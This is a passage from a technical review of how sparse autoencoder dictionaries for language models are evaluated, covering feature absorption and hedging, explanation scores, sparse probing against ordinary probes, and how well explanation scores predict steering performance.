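Spelling is convenient to study because the labels need no annotation and the hierarchy is exact, since the word "short" always starts with S. Few other concepts are so clear-cut. The toy experiments suggest that looser hierarchies produce weaker absorption, so first-letter results may overstate the problem for a concept like sarcasm, though they could understate it for concepts with many common special cases. Chanin and colleagues worry most about uses in which a latent has to catch every instance of a behaviour, such as bias or deception, and the spelling test doesn't measure absorption for those behaviours.

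SAEBench computes its absorption score over the model's vocabulary, counting rare and common words equally. A dictionary is more likely to have dedicated latents for common words, so the share of absorbed words may be higher in ordinary text than in the vocabulary.

The test also needs a model that can spell, which is less certain for very small models such as Pythia-160M. The original version stops working around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention moves the letter information to the end of the prompt, so deleting latents at the word itself no longer affects the answer. SAEBench's version works at every layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the absorbed direction.

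Chanin left absorption out of his 2026 audit because it diagnoses a specific fault and isn't meant to measure general quality.

### Why missed cases barely lower the explanation score

In SAEBench's explanation test, four of the 14 windows come from text on which the latent fires. A missed instance of the concept in one of these windows can't lower the score, because the latent fires elsewhere in the window and the judge is right to mark it. Only the ten random windows can reveal a miss, when one contains the concept but the latent doesn't fire.

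The expected loss is easy to estimate. What follows is a calculation from the benchmark's design, not a published result, and it makes these assumptions:

- The description names the concept correctly, and the judge marks every window that contains it.
- The concept appears in 1 of 200 windows, never more than once in a window, and the latent misses half of these cases at random.
- A random window counts as activating only if the latent fires in it, as in the procedure that Wang and colleagues describe.

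On average, $10 \times \frac{1}{200} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.025$ of the random windows contain a missed case. Each one costs the latent 1/14 of its score:

$$\frac{0.025}{14} \approx 0.002$$

A latent that misses half of its concept would therefore score 0.998 on average instead of 1. About 39 out of 40 such latents would still score 1, and the other would lose 0.071 for one window. If the benchmark treated every random window as non-activating, the misses would not affect the score, because the judge would lose the point whether or not the latent fired.

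Even if every latent in a dictionary had this fault, the mean score would fall by only 0.002. That is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.004 that Chanin found when scoring one Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds.

The loss grows with the frequency of the concept:

| Windows with the concept | Cases missed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 0.0002 |
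| 1 in 200 | 5% | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 200 | 50% | 0.002 |
| 1 in 20 | 50% | 0.018 |
| 1 in 5 | 50% | 0.071 |

So the score can reflect missed cases of very common concepts. First letters are common enough for this, but they violate the assumption that each window contains only one case. A window with "short" often contains another S-word on which the latent fires as usual, so the score doesn't reflect the miss.

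The absorbing latents may get excellent scores. "The word 'short'" is an easy description to write and to test, and the S direction in the latent's decoder doesn't affect the score. A dictionary could therefore raise its mean score by using dozens of word latents for part of a general latent's role. This may be one reason wider dictionaries in SAEBench tend to have both better explanation scores and more absorption.

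### Tests that look for missed cases

The obvious remedy is to choose some test windows because they contain the described concept. If four such windows replaced four of the random ones, the latent that misses half of its cases would fail to fire on two of them on average. Its score would fall by 2/14, or 0.14, about 80 times as much as before.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, list earlier work that tried versions of this by using a latent's description to write new text or to search a dataset for matching passages. They point out that with either method, the description may be at fault if the latent doesn't activate. For example, the month latent from earlier would fail on "we moved in June" only because its description is too broad.

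Their own method gives GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a latent, without a description of the latent, and asks for ten similar passages. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. In early trials, adding a description to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

The team applied this to a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents. Of the 1,347 latents with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Chance can't explain these numbers, even with only ten passages per latent. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the passages were independent, only about two would score 0.5 or less. Across all the latents tested, the correlation between sensitivity and explanation score was 0.24.

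These results depend on the new passages being similar to the old ones. In a blind test, human raters judged 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their latents, and called 79% of them indistinguishable from the latent's real examples. They said the same of 83% of the passages that did activate the latent. Most of the failures therefore seem to be genuine misses.

The 6% applies only to the 2,061 latents that Tian and colleagues kept from a sample of 10,000. They dropped latents that fired too rarely and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Latents that depend on long contexts are therefore underrepresented, and they could be more or less sensitive than those kept.

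Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65k latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and it was higher at a higher L0. Absorption also gets worse with width and improves at a higher L0, but it is probably not the only cause of missed cases, because sensitivity also fell with width in Matryoshka dictionaries, where absorption hardly increases.

### Hedging: the opposite problem in narrow dictionaries

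Narrowing a dictionary reduces absorption but worsens a different fault, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes. When a dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated concepts separately, it tends to mix part of one concept into the latent for the other.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
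| Relation between the concepts | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each concept | Too few |
| Effect on the general latent | Encoder changes, decoder stays clean | Both change in the same way |
| Gets worse with | Greater width | Smaller width |

One of the paper's toy cases shows the incentive. A general feature $f_1$ appears alone in 30% of activations and together with a specific feature $f_2$ in another 10%, and the dictionary has a single latent. If the latent points along $f_1$, it misses $f_2$ whenever $f_2$ appears, and the average squared error is 0.10. The best unit-length direction is about $0.96 f_1 + 0.29 f_2$, which reduces the error to 0.07. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because $f_2$ never appears without $f_1$, so the mixed latent fires no more often than one along $f_1$ alone.

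For the same reason, this kind of hedging would be hard to detect with the explanation test. The latent still fires exactly when $f_1$ is present, so it could match the description "$f_1$" perfectly and still have a mixed decoder direction. However, the explainer might write too narrow a description, because the latent's strongest activations now come from text with both features.

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, the team added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. They then measured how much further the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones than along random directions. Hedging was far worse at widths of 4,096 and below, but still present at 65,536. In one case, a new latent for stylesheet links in web pages took over part of a latent for "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links.

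L0 had a smaller effect than width, though BatchTopK dictionaries with a very low L0 showed somewhat more hedging. This hedging and the low recall of first-letter latents at low L0 may help explain why both architectures in *Sparse but Wrong* did poorly on sparse probing when L0 was low.

Matryoshka dictionaries reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their first groups are in effect very narrow dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss, multiplying the weight by a constant at each step from a larger group to the next smaller one. They trained ten dictionaries per setting, each with 32,768 latents. A multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results on sparse probing and TPP than either a standard Matryoshka dictionary or one without nesting, and absorption stayed low. However, SCR improved at higher multipliers, and the team couldn't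 fully explain why its results differed from those of TPP.

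## Probing: whether known concepts sit in a few latents

The explanation score averages over latents chosen at random, whereas sparse probing uses only the best latents for each labelled concept. A dictionary can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. Take two invented dictionaries with ten latents each:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation scores | 0.93 for all ten latents | 0.95 for three latents, 0.75 for seven |
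| Mean explanation score | **0.93** | 0.81 |
| Accuracy of best latent, French text | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy of best latent, nurses' biographies | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of best latent, positive reviews | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mean probing accuracy | 0.65 | **0.90** |

Each latent in dictionary A responds to one particular word, which makes it easy to describe, but none covers a whole concept. Dictionary B has three latents that match the concepts and seven that are hard to describe. A's latents are easier to describe on average, but B is more useful for detecting nurses' biographies.

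The imbalance is greater in real dictionaries. With one latent per concept, SAEBench's 35 probing tasks use at most 35 of the 65,536 latents in its widest dictionaries. A random sample of 1,000 latents would include an average of about 0.5 of those 35. If a new training method raised the explanation scores of all 35 from 0.75 to 1, the dictionary's mean score would rise by about 0.0001. The two measures can agree only if changes that improve the probed latents also improve the rest.

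*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, a dictionary in which most latents each fire on one specific pair of neighbouring tokens and a small group does all the reconstruction. If 63,232 pair latents score 0.95 and 2,304 reconstructing latents score 0.60, the mean is 0.94. The team, at Google DeepMind, recommends also reporting an average weighted by how often each latent fires, which here would be close to 0.60. The weighted average still can't replace a probing test, because a good latent for nurses may fire very rarely and so barely affect it.

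Most of the published evidence is about whether a dictionary beats an ordinary probe. That is a separate question from whether the explanation score predicts which dictionary works best for probing.

### Do dictionaries beat ordinary probes?

An ordinary probe is a classifier trained on the whole activation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary probes with dictionary probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets, including tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, happy tweets and the names of basketball players. The main experiments used each text's last-token activation in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and the team repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

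The dictionary probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents, chosen the same way as in SAEBench. The ordinary probes used five methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on the activation's main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. All results are AUC values.

In practice, a researcher would try several methods and keep the one that does best on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues imitated this with a test they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they selected the best method on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, once with only the ordinary methods available and once with dictionary probes added. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, a dictionary probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding these probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.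 This can happen when an added method sometimes does best on validation data by luck.

The team had expected dictionaries to help more under difficult conditions, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidents of the training data. They tried four such conditions:

| Condition | Range tested | Effect of dictionary probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
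| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | 8 datasets with altered test texts | Often worse |

For label noise and covariate shift, the team compared a single dictionary probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data would have represented the test data poorly.

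One of the covariate shift tasks shows how a dictionary probe can fail. A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 after the team translated them into French, because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase. The team also asked a language model to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC on shifted texts by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on another. The shift had lowered it by far more, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

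These negative results seemed to conflict with work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who reported in 2024 that dictionary probes had a slight advantage on one dataset. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which dictionary probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the ordinary probes combine tokens with learned weights, and the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent improvement came from a weak baseline. The paper mentions 60 datasets for this experiment, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the comparison is based on very few wins.

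Smith and colleagues studied one task in more depth, detecting harmful intent in prompts to a chatbot. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. The test prompts included jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's refusals) not seen in training, and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

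A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and over 0.999 on the shifted prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents did almost perfectly on unshifted test prompts but clearly worse on shifted ones. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

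The team also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation. Their AUC was lower than that of the probe on the original activation, by 0.002 on unshifted test prompts and by 0.048 on shifted ones (0.039 with the fine-tuned dictionary). With the 0.048 loss, the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs, up from less than 0.1%. The reconstruction therefore loses information that matters mainly on shifted prompts.

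The DeepMind team lowered the priority of fundamental research on SAEs, partly because of these results. It also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning.

### What the failures say about dictionaries

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), which argues for a different use of dictionaries, points out that a reconstruction can't contain more information about a token than the original activation. This helps explain why dictionary probes do worse than probes on the original activations when data is plentiful. It doesn't explain why they fail to help when data is scarce, since a well-chosen set of latents could then help more than the lost information hurts.

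Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the dictionary may lack the right latents, or that it may represent misleading cues just as well as the real signal. Their experiment can't show which of these explanations apply.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, rather than a claim about SAEs. Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied that a method justified on practical grounds should be useful for tasks people care about, and that such a large gap implies the dictionary failed to find the right concepts.

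Marks is right that losing to an ordinary probe doesn't prove that a dictionary decomposes activations badly. But the result on reconstructions is stronger evidence of a problem, because it shows that relevant information is lost even when the probe isn't limited to a few latents.

### Detection versus discovery

Descriptions of latents can reveal problems in the data even when the latents don't outperform a probe. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of intent. The team corrected this imbalance before the main experiments, and the correction also helped the ordinary probes.

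Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. A latent that fires mainly on full stops distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often. When the team then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which points to the same flaw.

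Their other example is CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent appeared to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the labels really were ungrammatical. Logistic regression exposed similar errors. The team had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them.

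The latent and the logistic regression had about the same overall accuracy when tested against the majority vote. The latent did much better on the mislabelled sentences, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. This result therefore doesn't show that the latent is the better grammar detector.

Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are most valuable when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept matters. Probing and steering start with a known concept, and many other methods can handle those tasks. In one study they describe, researchers trained a dictionary on representations of news headlines, selected latents that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and turned the descriptions of those latents into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, which included prompting a language model directly, and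 human raters found them more helpful.

Missed cases also matter less in this setting, because once a latent has suggested a concept, a researcher can label the texts for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the latent. A clear description is more important here than complete coverage, so the explanation score may be a better guide for discovery than for detection, though none of these studies tests that.

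The dataset flaws are a partial counterexample to Peng and colleagues' argument, because finding them was a form of discovery and a simple probe did it as well as the dictionary. However, the team ran the probe after the latents had revealed the problem, when the answer was easier to recognise. An ordinary probe also gives only one direction per dataset, while a dictionary can offer several separate clues.

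A description can also be wrong about a latent that works well as a probe. In the same study, one latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was about names of researchers and scientific authors, so a search of the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

### Does the explanation score predict which dictionary probes best?

There is much less evidence on this question, mainly trends across training time, width and L0, plus a few experiments that changed one thing about a dictionary and measured both scores.

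Chanin followed four dictionaries over 1.5 billion training tokens, and both the explanation score and probing accuracy rose throughout. A researcher could therefore use either measure to tell a barely trained dictionary from a finished one.

Explanation scores and probing results agree less about width and L0. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width made little difference to their probes and that a higher L0 helped. In SAEBench, explanation scores tended to be higher for wider dictionaries and lower L0. Choosing a dictionary by explanation score would therefore often give a worse L0 for probes like these. The conflict may be smaller for single-latent probes, which did best at intermediate L0 in SAEBench.

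Probing scores differ little between dictionary architectures. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight architectures, using SAEBench dictionaries with 16k latents, and found that the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. SAEBench's own probing scores also fell within a narrow range, although every dictionary clearly beat the 65% accuracy of probes on single entries of the activation.

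A change to the encoder had a much larger effect. In a standard SAE, a latent's value depends on the length of the activation vector as well as its direction, so some latents end up firing on long vectors almost regardless of content. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced the usual product of encoder row $w_i$ and activation $x$ with a score based on

$$\lVert x \rVert^a \cos(x, w_i)$$

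With $a = 1$ length counts in full, as in a standard SAE, and with $a = 0$ only direction counts. Training was free to choose $a$ and settled at about 0.26 when all latents shared one value. On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents and equally good reconstruction, the results were:

| Encoder | Probing, one latent | Latents judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.667 | 20.1% |
| Cosine, shared $a$ | 0.808 | 21.3% |
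| Cosine, separate $a$ for each latent | 0.813 | 19.2% |

The explanation test used 1,000 latents per dictionary, so the differences in the last column are within sampling error. That column gives no reason to prefer either cosine dictionary, even though both gained at least 14 points in probing. The gain came from only eight datasets, which need very few latents, so a random sample could easily miss the latents responsible. Language and code detection improved most, while the standard encoder did better on sentiment.

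Explanation scores can also rise with little change in probing accuracy. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares standard dictionaries with versions that bypass massive activations, the extremely large values that occur at a few positions inside many language models. On Pythia-1.4B, the bypass raised the explanation AUC of the 100 most important latents from 0.551 to 0.732. When the explainer and judge swapped roles, the rise was smaller, from 0.669 to 0.743. Average probing accuracy over four tasks changed by less than one percentage point on each model tested, but each probe used 20 latents, which may have masked changes in individual latents. Explanation scores fell on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

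In the DeepMind experiments, resetting some of a dictionary's latents before fine-tuning it on chat data could improve probing even when the dictionary's frequency-weighted explanation score fell below that of the original chat dictionary. Smith and colleagues suggest that the new latents had less training than the ones they replaced, but that the old ones had contributed to the explanation score without helping to detect harmful intent.

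## Steering: ninety dictionaries ranked by explanation and by control

Steering adds a latent's decoder direction to the activation and changes what the model writes, whereas probing only reads the latent's values. Steering also takes much longer to test. Wang and colleagues needed 15 to 23 hours per dictionary to compute a steering score, but only 8 to 12 minutes for an explanation score. Researchers could save a lot of time if the explanation score predicted the steering score. Across 90 dictionaries, the team found that it does, but only weakly.

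### How the comparison worked

The team trained 30 dictionaries on each of three language models, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, layer 17 of Qwen-2.5-3B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Each set of 30 combines five architectures (ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK) with six target L0 values from 50 to 820. Every dictionary has 16,384 latents, so the experiment does not test the effect of width.

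For each dictionary, the team ran the SAEBench explanation test on 1,000 latents, drew 100 of them at random, and averaged both of the dictionary's scores over those 100. The steering procedure comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The model answered ten general instructions at six steering strengths, and GPT-4o-mini rated how well each answer expressed the concept in the latent's description, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings. The team used five of the instructions to pick the best strength for each latent and the other five to compute the reported score.

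Most latents steered badly. The average score was 0.13 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.17 on Qwen and 0.14 on Gemma-2-9B, out of a possible 2.

### A weak correlation that depends on L0

Across all 90 dictionaries, Kendall's tau between the two scores was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, this means the better-explained dictionary also steered better in about 65% of pairs (interval 58% to 71%).

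Wang and colleagues also computed tau within subgroups. The last column gives the chance of a tau at least this far from zero if the two scores were unrelated.

| Subgroup | Tau | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 of 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 | 0.003 |
| L0 of 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 | 0.07 |
| L0 of 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 | 0.38 |
| L0 of 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 | 0.37 |
| L0 of 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 | 0.28 |
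| L0 of 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 | 0.85 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Gated | −0.20 | −0.55 to 0.19 | 0.26 |
| JumpReLU | 0.42 | 0.06 to 0.72 | 0.02 |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.65 | 0.04 |
| TopK | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 | −0.06 to 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.66 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.53 | 0.02 |

Six subgroups have values distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level: an L0 of 50, JumpReLU, ReLU, TopK, Qwen and Gemma-2-9B. After a strict correction for running 14 tests, only the L0 of 50 and Qwen remain. None of the negative values is distinguishable from zero, so there is no good evidence that, among Gated or very dense dictionaries, the better-explained ones steer worse.

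The decline with L0 is probably real, since tau falls fairly steadily from 0.54 to around zero. At the three lowest L0 values, which cover most dictionaries that people use, tau averages 0.36, meaning that the two rankings agree on the order of 68% of pairs. The explanation test may contribute to the decline, because when a dictionary is very dense, the feature being tested fires in many of the "random" windows.

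### What the pairs have in common

The 90 dictionaries form 4,005 pairs, but in 2,700 of these the two dictionaries are for different language models, so nobody has to choose between them. Pooling dictionaries across models can create a correlation, but the published figures suggest that it didn't here. Tau averages 0.33 within the three models, which implies about 0.28 for pairs from different models.

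L0 is a bigger problem. Among dictionaries with matched L0, tau averages only 0.17, which means the better-explained dictionary also steers better in about 58% of pairs. The interval runs from −0.03 to 0.36, so the result is compatible with no relationship. For pairs with different L0, the implied tau is about 0.32. Part of the overall agreement therefore seems to come from sparser dictionaries tending to do better on both scores.

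Another result in the paper points the same way. Tau between loss recovered and the explanation score is −0.433, and between loss recovered and steering it is −0.243. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training for reconstruction shapes interpretability more than steering. But both values are negative, meaning that dictionaries with better reconstruction did worse on both scores, and the simplest explanation is that a higher L0 improves reconstruction while making latents less clear. A standard formula for partial correlation shows how much of the original tau remains once loss recovered is held constant:

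$$\frac{0.298 - (-0.433)(-0.243)}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.433^2)(1 - 0.243^2)}} \approx 0.22$$

Even the matched groups mix language models, so 75 of the 105 pairs at each L0 compare dictionaries for different models. A researcher usually has to choose between architectures for one model at a similar L0. The experiment contains 180 pairs that represent this choice, but the paper gives no separate tau for them.

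Sampling noise, however, pulls tau towards zero. With only 100 latents per dictionary and five test instructions per latent, both scores are noisy, so the true correlation could be somewhat stronger than 0.30.

### The same description on both sides

The two scores also share a judge and, more importantly, a description of each latent. The explanation test uses the description to predict where the latent fires, and the steering test uses it to define the concept the steered text should express. If the explainer misdescribes a good latent, both scores fall, which makes them agree more than they should.

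A vague description can lower a latent's explanation score and raise its steering score. One latent in a ReLU dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", has an explanation score of only 0.57, presumably because so broad a description gives the judge little help in sorting passages. Yet its steering score is 1.32, nearly ten times the average. Almost any fluent answer contains words for actions, so the text could earn a high concept rating without any steering. Wang's sample of its steered text, about a shop opening a new branch, does not rule this out.

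At the other extreme, a BatchTopK latent for the symbol pi in mathematical expressions has an explanation score of 1.00 and a steering score of 0. Its description is precise, so the steered text fails unless it mentions pi.

It's hard to say which of these two effects is larger. Rating unsteered answers against the same descriptions and subtracting those ratings would remove much of the second effect, but the steering score has no such baseline.

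### What a latent detects and what it promotes

The two scores could diverge even if the descriptions were perfect, because the explanation score doesn't depend on the decoder direction, and a latent that detects a concept may not make the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly reflect patterns in the text the model has read, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what it writes next.

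Both measures start from the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step directly to a latent's decoder direction. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that are on this list.

The output score comes from an experiment. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", once normally and once with the latent strongly amplified. Let $r$ be the rank of the best-placed token from the list among the model's predictions, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase, caused by the amplification, in

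$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Two latents from Gemma-2-2B show the difference:

| | Layer 8, latent 9508 | Layer 22, latent 8827 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens promoted, by the logit lens | "primary" and variants | "hair" and variants |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Text when steered | Repeats "school" | Describes a girl with messy hair |

The first latent fires on the word "primary", so a description of its inputs would be easy to write and test. When Arad and colleagues amplified it, the model continued with "school", as if it had just read "primary". That effect is sensible but differs from what the description would suggest, so a judge looking for the word "primary" would give the steered text a low score.

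The team measured 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores near zero. In the last third, this was reversed. Few latents scored high on both, and in the middle layers both scores were low. All of Wang's dictionaries come from middle layers, where few latents directly affect the next token. The correlation between explanation and steering could differ in later layers, which Wang's experiments don't cover.

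The output score depends on the logit lens list, so a latent that promotes an idea through many different words, or only through the computations of later layers, may score low and still steer well.

### Selecting latents by their effect

Since most latents steer badly, a researcher would normally look for the few that work. Wang and colleagues propose choosing them by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. Let $p_{\max}$ be the probability of the most likely next token after a neutral phrase. In the version that worked best, the measure is

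$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\max}^{\text{steered}} + \log p_{\max}^{\text{normal}}$$

If amplifying a latent raises the top probability from 0.20 to 0.60, $\Delta C$ is −1.10. $\Delta C$ is positive for a latent that makes the model less certain and near zero for one that has little effect. The method detects large changes in either direction. It requires no description of the latent, and the change in confidence may be unrelated to the latent's concept.

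The average steering scores rose considerably:

| Model | No selection | Selected by output score | Selected by token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The paper's headline figure is a 52.52% improvement from selecting features by token confidence instead of output score. That number is the average gap in percentage points between the two methods' gains over no selection (146%, 133% and 104% for token confidence, and 75%, 70% and 80% for output score). Dividing the token confidence scores in the table by the output score results gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. Output score did better in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and architecture, including Gated dictionaries on Gemma-2-9B, where it reached 0.389 and token confidence reached 0.143.

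The gain over no selection is probably inflated as well. For each dictionary, the team formed several groups of latents from the two ends of the ranking, some with only one to five latents, measured how well each group steered, and kept the best. Picking the best of many small groups raises the score even if the ranking is worthless. Suppose that 10% of latents have a steering score of 1 and the rest score 0, so the mean is 0.10. If the ranking were random, the best of the groups made up of the first one, two, three, four or five latents from either end would have an expected score of about 0.36. This example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that a large increase over the average latent doesn't prove that the selection method works. Testing the chosen group on new instructions would remove part of this bias, and using one fixed group size for every dictionary would remove most of it.

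After selection, the rank correlation (tau) between the explanation and steering scores fell from 0.298 to 0.082, with an interval of −0.06 to 0.22. TopK was the only subgroup with a correlation distinguishable from zero (0.47, p = 0.008), and that result was not significant after correction for 14 tests. An earlier preprint by Wang and colleagues reported −0.069, but that was the correlation between the explanation score and the percentage gain from selection. A dictionary that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the later figure of 0.082 is a better test.

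The paper concludes that interpretability does not predict which dictionaries contain the best steering latents. That may be true, but the design makes a low tau likely even if it isn't. The steering score now depends on a selected group that may contain only a few latents, so it is much noisier, while the explanation score is still averaged over all 100. Comparing the two scores doesn't show whether the selected latents are easy to explain.

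In a separate, more direct experiment on individual latents, the team steered with only the best-explained 10% of each dictionary's sampled latents. Compared with using all of them, the steering score was about 35% lower on Gemma-2-2B and 19% lower on Gemma-2-9B, but 10% higher on Qwen. On the two Gemma models, then, picking latents by explanation score was worse than picking at random, even though dictionaries with higher average scores tended to steer slightly better. These results are compatible because the pattern among latents within a dictionary can differ from the pattern in averages across dictionaries. One possible reason for the lower scores on Gemma is that latents with near-perfect explanation scores often represent a single symbol or word, such as pi, which is hard to work naturally into an answer to an unrelated instruction.

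### Simple baselines and a reply

A dictionary can also be the best of a set and still be a poor tool for steering. When Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench in January 2025, they compared latents from Gemma Scope with simpler methods on two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer they took 500 concepts from the latents' descriptions on Neuronpedia. They tested how well each method detects a concept in text, as an AUC, and how well it steers:

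| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means beat the latents on both tests, even though it is one of the simplest steering methods. Its direction is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

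The last two rows are the most relevant to the explanation score. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised their detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods, but did not improve steering. We would expect this from the distinction between input and output features, because a latent that detects a concept well may have little effect on the model's output.

Wu and colleagues partly blamed the automated descriptions, which tend to be about individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Arad and colleagues blamed the choice of latents. They repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B and dropped latents with an output score below 0.1, which raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Their claim of a two- to threefold improvement compares these results with the lower scores in AxBench. Compared with their own unfiltered results,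 the improvement is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, whereas the other methods were scored on all 500. Filtering helps someone who can choose among many latents, but is of little use to someone who needs one particular concept whose latent has a low output score.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automated descriptions with topic tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts. For each latent, they computed the share of each post's tokens on which it fires, then looked for the tag that best matched the posts with a high share. They measured the match with a version of the F1 score that corrects for rare tags. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts and latents with an output score above 0.001, and took the 50 best pairs of latent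 and tag.

On several of the 11 forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. This considerably strengthens the case for dictionaries, but LoRA was tested on AxBench's original concepts, while the latents were tested on simpler tags such as "baseball". Prompting scored higher with the tags than with the original concepts, and LoRA probably would too. The same method failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

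Some of the judge's ratings were too harsh. A latent tagged "cavalry" made the model write about a horse, and one tagged "spain" made it write a code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave both answers 0 for the concept. Errors like these lower the steering scores of latents that work in any study that uses this kind of judge, including Wang's.

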